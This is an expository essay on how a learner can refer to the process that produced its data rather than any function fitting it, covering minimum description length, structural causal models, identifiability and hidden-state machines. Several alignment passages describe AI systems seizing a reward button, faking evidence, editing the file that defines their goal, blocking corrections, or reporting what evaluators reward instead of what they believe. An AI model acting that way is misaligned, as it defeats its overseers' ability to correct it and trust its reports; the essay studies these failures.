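# Referring to the process that produced the data, rather than to any function that fits it

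## Fitting the outputs and picking out the process that made them

A learning system usually starts from a record of inputs and outputs that some person, object or mechanism produced. Many different rules can reproduce the same record. Often any of these rules is acceptable, as long as its outputs are right. But sometimes the designers want to refer to the thing that produced the record, and a rule that only matches the record isn't enough. Statisticians face this difference when they ask what data can establish about causes, philosophers when they ask how a name comes to refer to one person and not another, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when they try to specify human values by pointing at the people who hold them.

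Suppose a judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at a terminal, which saves each question and answer to a file. The judge then goes home, and someone gives the file to a learner.

A lookup table containing only the recorded questions and their answers can reproduce this file. So can a fitted function, which is a rule with adjustable numbers that someone has tuned until its outputs match the recorded answers. Unlike the table, the function also returns an output for questions nobody has asked. A simulation of the judge can reproduce the file by copying the steps that lead her from question to answer, including her memory and her tendency to say no when she is tired. The judge herself might well reproduce it less accurately than the other three, since people who face the same question two weeks later often change their answer.

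Any rule that reproduces the record to the required accuracy is a fitting function, whatever goes on inside it. The process is the particular physical system or chain of events, with a place and a date, that produced the record. In philosophers' terms, a good simulation may be the same *type*, or kind, of mechanism as the judge, but it is a different *token*, or particular instance, from the one that typed those answers.

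### Choosing a function by its loss

Write $q_1,\dots,q_{1000}$ for the questions and $a_1,\dots,a_{1000}$ for the answers. The learner needs a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, the set of functions it can choose from (all neural networks of a certain shape, say). It also needs a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how far a function's output lies from the recorded answer. With yes-or-no answers the loss can simply be 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The fitting objective is

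$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\ell\big(f(q_i),a_i\big),$$

and for a new question $q$ the system outputs $\hat f(q)$. This is the ordinary recipe of machine learning, much as *The worst of both worlds* (2022) lays it out: define a loss, then search the space of model configurations for the function that minimises it. No term in the formula stands for the judge.

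Zero loss is also easy to achieve, since even the lookup table has it. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to answer ten more questions that the judge never saw, and each extends a perfect fit to another perfect fit. Choosing among them requires a criterion besides the loss, and one well-developed proposal is to prefer whichever takes the fewest bits to write down.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

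In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald presents learning as data compression. Suppose two people both have the 1,000 questions, and one wants to send the other the answers. Sending them raw takes 1,000 bits. The sender can instead transmit a hypothesis $H$, which takes $L(H)$ bits, and then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the data $D$, which takes $L(D\mid H)$ bits. Say a 200-bit rule gets 950 answers right. Listing the fifty exceptions takes about 290 more bits, so the whole message is about 490 bits, roughly half the length of the raw answers.

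*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis that allows only the recorded data always reaches the minimum sum. If we count the whole 490-bit message, rule and exceptions together, as the hypothesis, the second part shrinks to nothing and the total stays the same. A compressed copy of the file therefore scores as well as the rule, so to select the rule we must separately require a short first part.

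A simplicity prior expresses the same preference as a probability. It gives a hypothesis of $k$ bits an initial weight of about $2^{-k}$, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. If we multiply this weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data and take the logarithm, we get the two-part sum with its sign reversed.

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal two-part codes, which can efficiently express any computable regularity, agree on the shortest total length up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This constant matters little for an enormous dataset, but with 1,000 one-bit answers, a constant of a few hundred bits could decide which hypothesis gives the shortest total.

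### Treating the source of the file as an unknown

The alternative starts from a world model, the learner's representation of what exists, what causes what, and how its data came about. A learner can hold many candidate world models at once, with a probability for each. In each of them something produced the file, and that something is a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Write $w$ for a world model and $J_w$ for whatever produced the file according to $w$. The pointing objective chooses the action

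$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \sum_w P(w\mid D)\;V(x,J_w),$$

where $V(x,J_w)$ is the value of doing $x$ given what $J_w$ is or would say. The phrase "whatever produced this file" serves as a pointer, a short specification that picks out a target without describing it in full.

Let $V$ be 1 when the system's answer matches what the judge would say, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the world models in which she would say yes to some new question have a total probability of 70 per cent. Answering yes then has an expected value of 0.7. A well-fitted function might also answer yes, and the two systems would usually be indistinguishable. But if calling the judge subtracts 0.1 and she is certain to tell the truth, calling her before answering is worth 0.9. The fitting objective doesn't reward that call, because the loss depends only on the file.

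An early version of this idea appears in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which describes three ways for an AI to frame its aim: as the content of some concept in its memory, as a fixed description, or as an external thing that its current description only approximates. An AI that aims at the content of a concept can succeed by rewriting the concept. An AI with a fixed description has a reason to block every correction. If the aim is an external thing, the AI can treat a correction as information about that thing. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar example, an AI whose goal is to realise the values described in an envelope whose contents it doesn't yet know.

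More formal treatments tend to treat the unknown as a function. LessWrong's *value learning* quotes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability given the history so far, and maximises expected value over the pool. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent's observed reward is evidence about a true utility function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has both kinds of object in one model. The designer's true reward function is a random variable, and the agent optimises a proxy, which it can infer from recorded choices. These are close to the judge case, but the judge and the envelope are particular things that someone could move, damage or replace, and an unknown function is not.

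### Three questions that tell the objectives apart

Suppose the file holds only property disputes and the new question concerns custody of a child. The fitting objective doesn't determine the output, since it measures loss only on data like the record, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes. The answer then depends on the hypothesis class, the prior and sometimes the random numbers used to start training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in areas from medical imaging to language processing, predictors with equally good scores on held-out data could behave very differently once in use. Under the pointing objective, the custody question is about what this woman, with her training and temper, would say. The learner may have no idea, but the question has an answer, and the learner can go and find it out.

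Suppose the learner finds out that a clerk typed forty of the answers while the judge was at lunch. The fitting objective still sums over those forty answers, so the same function minimises it. An engineer can delete them or add a column for who typed each answer, but then the engineer has done the part of the task that depends on where the data came from. Under the pointing objective, the forty answers are no longer direct evidence about the judge.

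Yudkowsky worked through a numerical example of this kind. An AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is "friendly", roughly what its makers would endorse, and it assumes that its programmers occasionally mislabel things and often don't comment. If the programmers type that the action is friendly, the probability rises to 99.86 per cent. If they type that it is unfriendly, the probability falls to 0.10 per cent. If they type nothing, it rises to 95.24 per cent, because these programmers are more likely to comment on unfriendly actions. If the AI learns that a passing visitor typed the words at random, and the programmers' own view is unknown, the probability should return to 90 per cent.

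Suppose the judge retires and the court replaces her with a program that returns her answer to every question. The fitting objective assigns the program the same loss because its outputs are the same. Whether the program satisfies the pointing objective depends on whether the designers meant a type of mechanism or a particular token of it. If they meant a type, a faithful simulation of the judge may count, but a gigantic lookup table with the same answers would not. If they meant the woman who sat at the terminal that day, the program is at best very good evidence of what she would say.

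### When the outputs are all one needs

A court administrator who wants to predict how many of next month's questions will get a yes doesn't need to identify the process that produces the answers. According to *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), learning can recover the probability of an output given an input as long as the data keep coming from the same process. The administrator can fit a function to 800 of the answers and test it on the other 200. Ten misses suggest an error rate of 5 per cent, give or take 1.5 percentage points, and that estimate applies to next month if the questions come from the same pool and the judge answers as she did before. The estimate stops applying once someone intervenes by setting a variable from outside, because causal facts about a process are not properties of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. *Evading the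 Simplicity Bias* (2021) stresses that even infinite data of the same sort won't supply those facts.

### Three ways to miss the target

A function can fit the recorded data and still be wrong outside it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on the gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance altogether. For a comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the right law every time.

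Prediction can sometimes lead to the mechanism. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took up the same problem with continuous coordinates and some noise in the training data, and varied how far back the transformer could look. It fitted ellipses when given a long window, but developed internal representations of force when the window was confined to the immediate past. The difference came from a built-in assumption that the next state depends only on the latest ones, which the designers had to supply.

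Survey researchers have files much like the judge's. In the Twin-2K-500 data, which *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses, each of 2,058 people answered 500 questions. Researchers hold out 88 of these to test "digital twins", language models that use one person's other answers to try to respond as that person would. The results so far are mixed. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and were not significantly more accurate than models given only the person's demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a better result on the General Social Survey, 0.86 compared with 0.74 from demographics. A score of 1.0 there means that the twin predicts people's answers as well as their own answers two weeks apart predict each other. A model can get a fair score by guessing what most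 people say, so *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) does not count low average error as evidence of individualized behaviour.

A twin that gets every possible question right can still fail to be the thing meant. A model with the twin at the terminal and a model with the judge there would give every possible answer the same probability, so the two are observationally equivalent as far as answers go. Either model is ideal for forecasting. But if the aim is to look after the judge, for example by protecting her when a ruling brings threats, a system that protects the twin has failed completely, and no further answers will expose the error.

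The pointing objective can fail in a different way, by picking out the wrong stage of the causal chain. The judge pressed keys, the keyboard sent signals, and the signals changed a file. "Whatever produced this file" describes the keyboard about as well as the judge. If a system's goal is defined by the keystrokes, it can press the keys itself, and if its goal is defined by the file's contents, it can edit the file. *Environmental goals*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes the same problem using a person who presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. A system can earn the reward just as well by showing the person a convincing fake apricot or by seizing the button.

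Adding probabilities does not solve this by itself. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that a system with adjustable weights on its goals may treat whatever adjusts the weights as correct by definition, and that calling the weights probabilities doesn't make them probabilities. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its makers, and no observation can refute that.

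*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, makes the hopeful case with the example of an owner who keeps calling an AI's actions "friendly". A system that maximises reward would try to make the word occur as often as possible. A system that treats the word as evidence of something hidden gains nothing by tricking the owner, because that only makes the evidence less reliable. One reader objected that the machine has no way to distinguish the label from the truth, so stealing the button is a perfectly valid generalisation of the data. The reply was that shouting "friendly" at an action makes it a training example without making it friendly. That reply is sound for a learner whose world model already represents friendliness separately from the word, but the objection is about how the data could produce that representation.

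## What data can establish about causal structure

A learner that treats the word "friendly" as evidence needs to know what causes the word, and a list of recorded words doesn't show the direction of causation. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out how much of a causal model each kind of data can determine, and under what assumptions.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

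The usual formal tool is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from four parts: background variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model; the variables $V$ inside the model; a function for each variable in $V$; and a probability distribution over $U$. The function

$$V_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\,U_i)$$

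computes $V_i$ from some of the other variables in $V$, which are its parents, and from some of the background. The model's graph has a point for each variable in $V$ and an arrow from each parent to the variable that depends on it. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

The expression $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ stands for an intervention that replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function and the distribution over $U$ unchanged. So $P(Y\mid X=x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$, while $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$ is the distribution $Y$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$.

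Let $X$ be how tired the judge is on a given day and $Y$ how irritable she is, each on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Perhaps tiredness makes her irritable:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=0.5X+N,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_X)=1,\ \ \mathrm{Var}(N)=0.75.$$

Or perhaps irritability keeps her awake at night:

$$Y=U_Y,\qquad X=0.5Y+M,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(U_Y)=1,\ \ \mathrm{Var}(M)=0.75.$$

In each model, the two background terms are independent and normal with mean 0. In the $X\to Y$ model, the variance of $Y$ is $0.25\times 1+0.75=1$, and its covariance with $X$ is 0.5. The $Y\to X$ model gives the same numbers with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Two means, two variances and a covariance determine a bivariate normal distribution, so the joint distributions are identical, and every diary of the judge's tiredness and temper has the same probability under both models.

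On days when $X$ happens to be 2, the mean of $Y$ is 1 in both models. If someone instead keeps the judge awake until $X$ reaches 2, the mean of $Y$ is still 1 in the $X\to Y$ model. In the $Y\to X$ model, this intervention stops her tiredness from depending on her temper and doesn't change her temper, so the mean of $Y$ is 0.

An association in observed data can even point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. In a medical example that Bareinboim and colleagues work through, 74 per cent of the people who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. Doctors in the example mostly prescribe the drug for hypertension, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, so most people who take it are already resistant. A function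 fitted to the hospital's records would predict survival well but would be a very poor guide to whether to give people the drug.

### Graphs that fit the same observations

With more than two variables, observation can orient some of the arrows. Let $W$ be the share of questions to which the judge says no that day. Tiredness might make her irritable, and irritability might make her refuse ($X\to Y\to W$). Irritability might cause both tiredness and refusals ($X\leftarrow Y\to W$). Or refusing people might make her irritable, which then keeps her awake ($X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow W$). In all three graphs, tiredness and refusals are independent once we hold irritability fixed. Among days when she is equally irritable, knowing how she slept doesn't help to predict how often she refused.

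In the graph $X\to Y\leftarrow W$, by contrast, tiredness and refusing a lot of people might each make her irritable. The two are independent overall but become dependent once we look only at irritable days. If she was irritable on a day when she had slept well, she probably refused a lot of people.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, turned this into a general test. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences, if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet, and it is unshielded if its two causes are not adjacent. If the functions can take any form, Markov equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same distributions. The first three graphs of the judge's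 day are Markov equivalent, while the collider graph is equivalent to no other graph.

Graphs in the same class can imply very different effects. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses these same graphs with linear effects $b$ and $c$ along the two arrows. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $W$ by $bc$ in the chain $X\to Y\to W$, but has no effect on $W$ in the other two graphs in the class.

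The classic method for finding the class is the PC algorithm. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent given some set of other variables, possibly empty. It then looks for unshielded colliders and orients any other arrows that these determine. PC relies on faithfulness, the assumption that independences in the data come from missing arrows rather than from effects that cancel. Suppose tiredness raises refusals by 0.25 through irritability but also lowers them by 0.25 directly, because a tired judge approves requests with little scrutiny. Tiredness and refusals are then uncorrelated overall but dependent given irritability, the pattern that a collider at irritability would produce. PC would therefore wrongly conclude that refusals cause irritability.

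Verma and Pearl cite a result that exact cancellation has measure zero, meaning that effect sizes chosen at random would produce it with probability 0. In a finite sample, however, near-cancellation looks the same as exact cancellation. For example, detecting a correlation of 0.02 takes about 10,000 observations. Ni points out that guarantees for finite samples often require a minimum size for every relevant association, which is a much stronger assumption than the absence of exact cancellation.

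### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl arranged causal questions in three layers. Observational questions concern $P(Y\mid X)$, interventional questions concern $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. We can answer all three kinds with a fully specified structural causal model. For a counterfactual, we use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables, replace a function as before, and recompute the outcome. In the drug example, this gives a chance of about 2 per cent that a person who went untreated and died would have lived with the treatment. No experiment could check that figure directly, because we can't observe what would have happened to the same person with the treatment.

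The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer don't determine those at the next. Another model agrees with it on everything at the lower layer but disagrees higher up. For a finite set of variables with finitely many values, a model's counterfactual probabilities form a list of numbers, which is a point in a many-dimensional space. "Almost every" means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in that space, just as a line has zero area in a square.

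But nobody has reason to think that the world's mechanisms come from a smooth distribution, and some ordinary ones are exceptions. If $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ always copies $X$, observation and experiment together settle every counterfactual. A keyboard that always writes the key the judge pressed is about as simple a mechanism.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves that the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones unless we rule out some models in advance. When the data contain any dependence, we can easily construct a rival model by letting a single hidden source set every variable at once. For the judge's file, the rival is a script that fixed the questions and answers together before the session began. It reproduces the file's statistics perfectly, but under this model, changing the question on the screen would not have changed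 the answer.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it requires some causal assumption from outside the data, which may be modest. The theorem doesn't measure how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) bounds the information in the answers at a higher layer given those at a lower one. It offers these bounds as one reason why training a model to predict observations doesn't necessarily make it competent about interventions.

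### What experiments leave open

Even an experimenter who can set any variable can't answer every counterfactual question. Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin $X$ to decide whether a question goes to the judge before or after lunch. Another fair coin $U$, which is unseen, stands for everything else that affects her. Her answer is $Y=U$ in one model and $Y=X\ \mathrm{xor}\ U$ in the other, where xor gives 1 when exactly one of the coins is 1.

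| $X$ | $U$ | $Y=U$ | $Y$ had $X$ differed | $Y=X$ xor $U$ | $Y$ had $X$ differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of $X$ and $Y$ has a probability of one quarter. Whether the clerk sends every question before lunch or after it, half the answers are yes in either model, so a trial with a million questions would show no effect of lunch on the rate of yes answers. But lunch changes none of the answers under $Y=U$ and reverses all of them under xor.

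Suppose a litigant was heard after lunch ($X=1$) and was refused ($Y=0$). An earlier slot would certainly have changed the outcome under the xor model, but certainly not under $Y=U$. Bareinboim and colleagues use almost the same pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died, where the difference between the models determines whether the treatment was to blame.

An objective that refers to a process can easily depend on counterfactuals about particular occasions, such as what the judge would have said to the forty questions that a clerk answered in her place. A further assumption can settle the coin case. If we know that lunch never turns a yes into a no, though it may turn a no into a yes, then xor is ruled out and the trial's null result means that lunch changed nobody's answer. But the trial provides no evidence for that assumption.

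### Assumptions that break the tie

Ni gives a definition that makes the role of assumptions explicit. Let $\mathcal M$ be the models we are willing to consider, $M_0$ the true one, $P_M$ the distribution that model $M$ gives to the observed data, and $\tau(M)$ the feature we care about, such as the direction of an arrow. The feature is identifiable if

$$\{\tau(M): M\in\mathcal M,\ P_M=P_{M_0}\}=\{\tau(M_0)\},$$

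that is, if every model in the class that fits the data equally well agrees on it. Collecting more data improves our estimate of $P_{M_0}$. To make an unidentifiable feature identifiable, we must shrink $\mathcal M$ or collect a different kind of data.

Non-normal noise is one way to shrink it. Keep the judge's $X\to Y$ model, but let tiredness be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the other influences on her temper be $+0.87$ or $-0.87$. The variances and the covariance are unchanged. If we fit the wrong direction by regressing $X$ on $Y$, the best coefficient is again 0.5. The residual $X-0.5Y$ is uncorrelated with $Y$, as regression residuals always are, but it isn't independent of $Y$. When $Y$ is 1.37, 0.37, $-0.37$ or $-1.37$, the residual is 0.32, $-1.18$, 1.18 or $-0.32$ respectively, so $Y$ determines it completely. If we fit the right direction by regressing $Y$ on $X$,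 the residual is independent of $X$.

LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses non-Gaussian noise to infer causal direction. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves for two variables that a linear relation with independent noise can hold in both directions only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. With many variables, LiNGAM recovers the whole DAG from observation alone. This requires that every effect is linear, the graph has no loops, no unmeasured variable causes two measured ones, and the noise terms are independent. Even then, noise that is close to Gaussian carries very little information about direction in a finite sample.

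With normal noise, we can instead assume that every noise term has the same variance. A cause then has a smaller variance than its effect, because the effect has its own noise in addition to the variation that comes from the cause. But the conclusion depends on the units. In the original pair of models, $X$ and $Y$ both have variance 1, and neither direction meets the assumption. If we measure irritability on a scale whose numbers are 15.5 per cent larger, the $X\to Y$ model has equal noise variances, and we conclude that tiredness is the cause. If we rescaled tiredness by the same factor instead, we would conclude from the same diary that irritability is the cause. Ni therefore treats rescaling the data as a modelling choice rather than harmless preparation.

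Curved relationships can also reveal causal direction. Suppose $Y=X^2+N$ with a little independent noise. When $Y$ is near 4, $X$ is near 2 or near $-2$, and when $Y$ is near 0, so is $X$. If $X$ were a function of $Y$ plus independent noise, changing $Y$ would only shift the distribution of $X$. A shift can't turn one cluster into two, so no model of this form fits in reverse. Ni credits the general method to Hoyer and colleagues (2008), who fit a function in each direction and keep the direction whose residuals are independent of the input. The method assumes that noise adds to the effect and does nothing else. If tiredness makes the judge's temper more erratic as well as worse, the residuals depend on the input even in the true direction. Yes-or-no answers don't have noise of this form, so they need other restrictions on the mechanism.

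Data from several environments provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose the court introduces night sittings, and the variance of the judge's tiredness rises from 1 to 4. If tiredness causes irritability, the slope of $Y$ on $X$ stays at 0.5, while the slope of $X$ on $Y$ changes from 0.5 to $2/1.75$, or about 1.14. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters and colleagues in 2016, searches for the variables whose relation to a target is stable across environments. The inference fails if the night sittings also change how her temper responds to tiredness, perhaps because the courtroom is noisier after dark, since the true relation then changes too. The method also requires knowing which diary entries came from which environment.

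Randomized experiments need fewer assumptions about noise or functional form. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments that are enough to recover the full graph on $N$ variables. If each experiment randomizes a single variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+1$ are enough, including a round of passive observation where one is needed. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

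The saving comes from separating many pairs of variables in each experiment. Randomizing $A$ but not $B$ shows whether $A$ directly affects $B$, while randomizing both shows nothing about the link between them. If the variables are numbered in binary and the $k$th experiment randomizes those whose $k$th digit is 1, some experiment will randomize exactly one variable of each pair, because any two numbers differ in some digit. Each pair also needs a second test that randomizes neither variable or only the other one, and the sets of randomized variables can be chosen to include it.

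The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is adjacent. An experimenter who already knows the Markov equivalence class usually needs far fewer experiments. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, conjectured that the number depends on the largest clique, a set of variables that are all adjacent to one another. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (2012) proved the conjecture, showing that if the largest clique has $\omega$ variables, $\lceil\log_2\omega\rceil$ experiments are sufficient and in the worst case necessary. If the class is an unoriented chain of 1,000 variables, $\omega$ is 2, and one experiment that randomizes alternate variables along the chain is enough. According to *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022), a method that picks its interventions at random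 needs on average on the order of $\log\log n$ interventions for $n$ variables.

Eberhardt and colleagues derive these counts for ideal conditions, assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback, no bias in which cases enter the sample, and perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment. They also let the experimenter set hundreds of variables at once, which is conceivable for gene expression but not feasible for a judge's upbringing.

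### Agents that adapt to change

Unlike the methods so far, which all start from data, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from a competent agent. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

Suppose an agent bets on whether the judge will say yes and wins 1 if it is right. We tell it that with probability $q$ someone will force the answer to be no. If the judge would otherwise say yes with probability $p$, the best bet is yes as long as $(1-q)p$ is above one half. If the agent switches its bet at $q=0.375$, we can infer that $p=0.8$. Now we tell it that someone will also keep the judge awake the night before. If it switches at $q=1/6$, then $p$ has fallen to 0.6, and we can infer from the agent's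 bets that tiredness affects the judge's answers. The proof generalises this procedure by querying the agent with mixtures of interventions, finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes, and reconstructing the graph and its probabilities from them. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition by induction. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on upstream.

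An optimal agent's decisions determine the exact DAG and joint distribution over all direct and indirect causes of utility. If the agent loses up to $\delta$ in expected utility compared with the best policy, one can still recover an approximate model, though weak arrows may be missing. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, the recovered graphs and probabilities became more accurate as the agents' losses shrank. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can compute good policies for all the changes.

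The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which set, shift or flip a variable regardless of the values of the others. These interventions cover all the environment's variables, including those the agent never observes, and the variables must include all common causes. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The theorem also holds only for almost all environments, because a variable that changes how much a payoff varies, but never its average, does not affect the agent's decisions. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown change is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

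Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't get around the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's decisions under interventions are already interventional information. They note that if the training data don't identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent can be robust in the required sense. An agent trained only on the judge's diary, for example, can't know whether to predict an irritability of 1 or 0 after someone keeps her awake. Their theorem therefore gives a reason to expect causal knowledge in a system that has proved robust to interventions. High accuracy on new cases of the familiar kind doesn't establish that robustness.

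Later work has relaxed several of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to shifts with competence at goals of several steps. They query an agent with either-or goals, for example whether an action will succeed at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or more often than that, and read off its estimate of the success rate from where its choice flips. If the agent's chance of reaching any goal of up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the estimate of a transition probability $P$ is off by at most

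$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.5$, $n=101$ and an agent only half as successful as the best, the error is at most 0.1. The bound is this small mainly because the horizon is long. An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no such model, and its choices don't usefully bound the transition probabilities. The proof covers finite environments that the agent observes fully and whose rules don't change.

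*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over the test goals, and allows it to act at random. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, such an agent's behaviour still yields an approximate model of what each action does. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect interventional model doesn't determine counterfactuals, for the reason the coins illustrate, and that the transition probabilities don't in general reveal how two features of the same moment affect each other.

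An agent can have an excellent causal model and still not answer questions from it as its developers intended. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use Richens and Everitt's notion of an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. Their example is an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine. One possible agent reports what it believes, while another gives the answer the evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators made no mistakes in training, both agents earned the same marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect.

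### A kind of mechanism and a particular thing

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of variables, functions and probabilities. When its assumptions hold, the methods above can identify some or all of these, and so establish what kind of mechanism relates the variables. Someone decides what the variables stand for before the methods are applied. Bareinboim and colleagues write that they will generally "dispense with the distinction between the underlying system and its SCM". That simplification is sensible for their purposes, but the designers who want to refer to one particular judge need the distinction.

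If two judges at separate terminals in a court respond to questions, tiredness and lunch in exactly the same way, a single structural causal model describes both. A learner that has identified every arrow and function in that model still doesn't know which woman typed the answers in the file. An experimenter could find out by interrupting the judge at the left-hand terminal and watching whether the file stops growing. The result would be causal knowledge about a particular person, but it would concern her because of where the experimenter was standing, which the model's equations don't record.

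We could add a variable for who typed, with the values 1 and 2, but it would help only once someone had matched each value to one of the two women. We can't do that from the file alone, because the model fits it equally well if we swap the two values throughout.

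## What outputs leave open about inner workings

Often the variables that matter in a system are not recorded, unlike tiredness and temper in a diary that has a column for each. The learner sees only the system's inputs and outputs, and has to infer how many hidden variables there are and how they affect each other. In the 1950s and 1960s, mathematicians worked out exactly how much can be inferred this way for two simple kinds of machine.

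### Buttons and lamps

In 1956 Edward Moore published an analysis of thought experiments on sequential machines. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and the current state determines the output. The experimenter can press buttons and read the output but can't open the case.

Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, which is off at first and switches on or off at every press. The box might contain a two-state machine that tracks whether the number of presses is odd or even. It might instead contain a four-state machine that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and lights the lamp on 1 and 3. No sequence of presses, however long, would reveal which machine is in the box.

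A simple procedure removes the surplus states. It groups states with the same output, then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeats the splitting until no group changes. In the four-state machine the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and a press always leads from one group to the other, so two states are enough. If we also discard states the machine can never reach, all machines with the same behaviour reduce to the same minimal machine, apart from state names.

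The minimal machine therefore describes the box's behaviour, and pressing the button provides no evidence of whether the box contains that machine. Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless we assume some limit on its size. After a thousand presses, for example, the box might still hold a machine that counts to 1,001 and then stops changing the lamp.

### Changing the internal coordinates

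Rudolf Kalman studied systems whose hidden state is a list of real numbers $x$, with input $u$ and output $y$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t.$$

If we describe the state by $z=Tx$ instead, for any invertible matrix $T$, the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and every input still produces the same output. Kalman proved that, conversely, any two minimal systems with the same input-output behaviour differ only by such a change of coordinates. A system is minimal if it has no more state variables than its behaviour requires.

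Suppose someone interrupts the judge once, and an observer scores the sharpness of her next four answers as 2, 0.7, 0.29 and 0.133. One model gives her two moods, irritation $a$ and alarm $b$. The interruption raises each by 1, and then irritation halves with every answer while alarm falls to a fifth:

$$a_{t+1}=0.5a_t,\quad b_{t+1}=0.2b_t,\quad y_t=a_t+b_t,\quad a_1=b_1=1.$$

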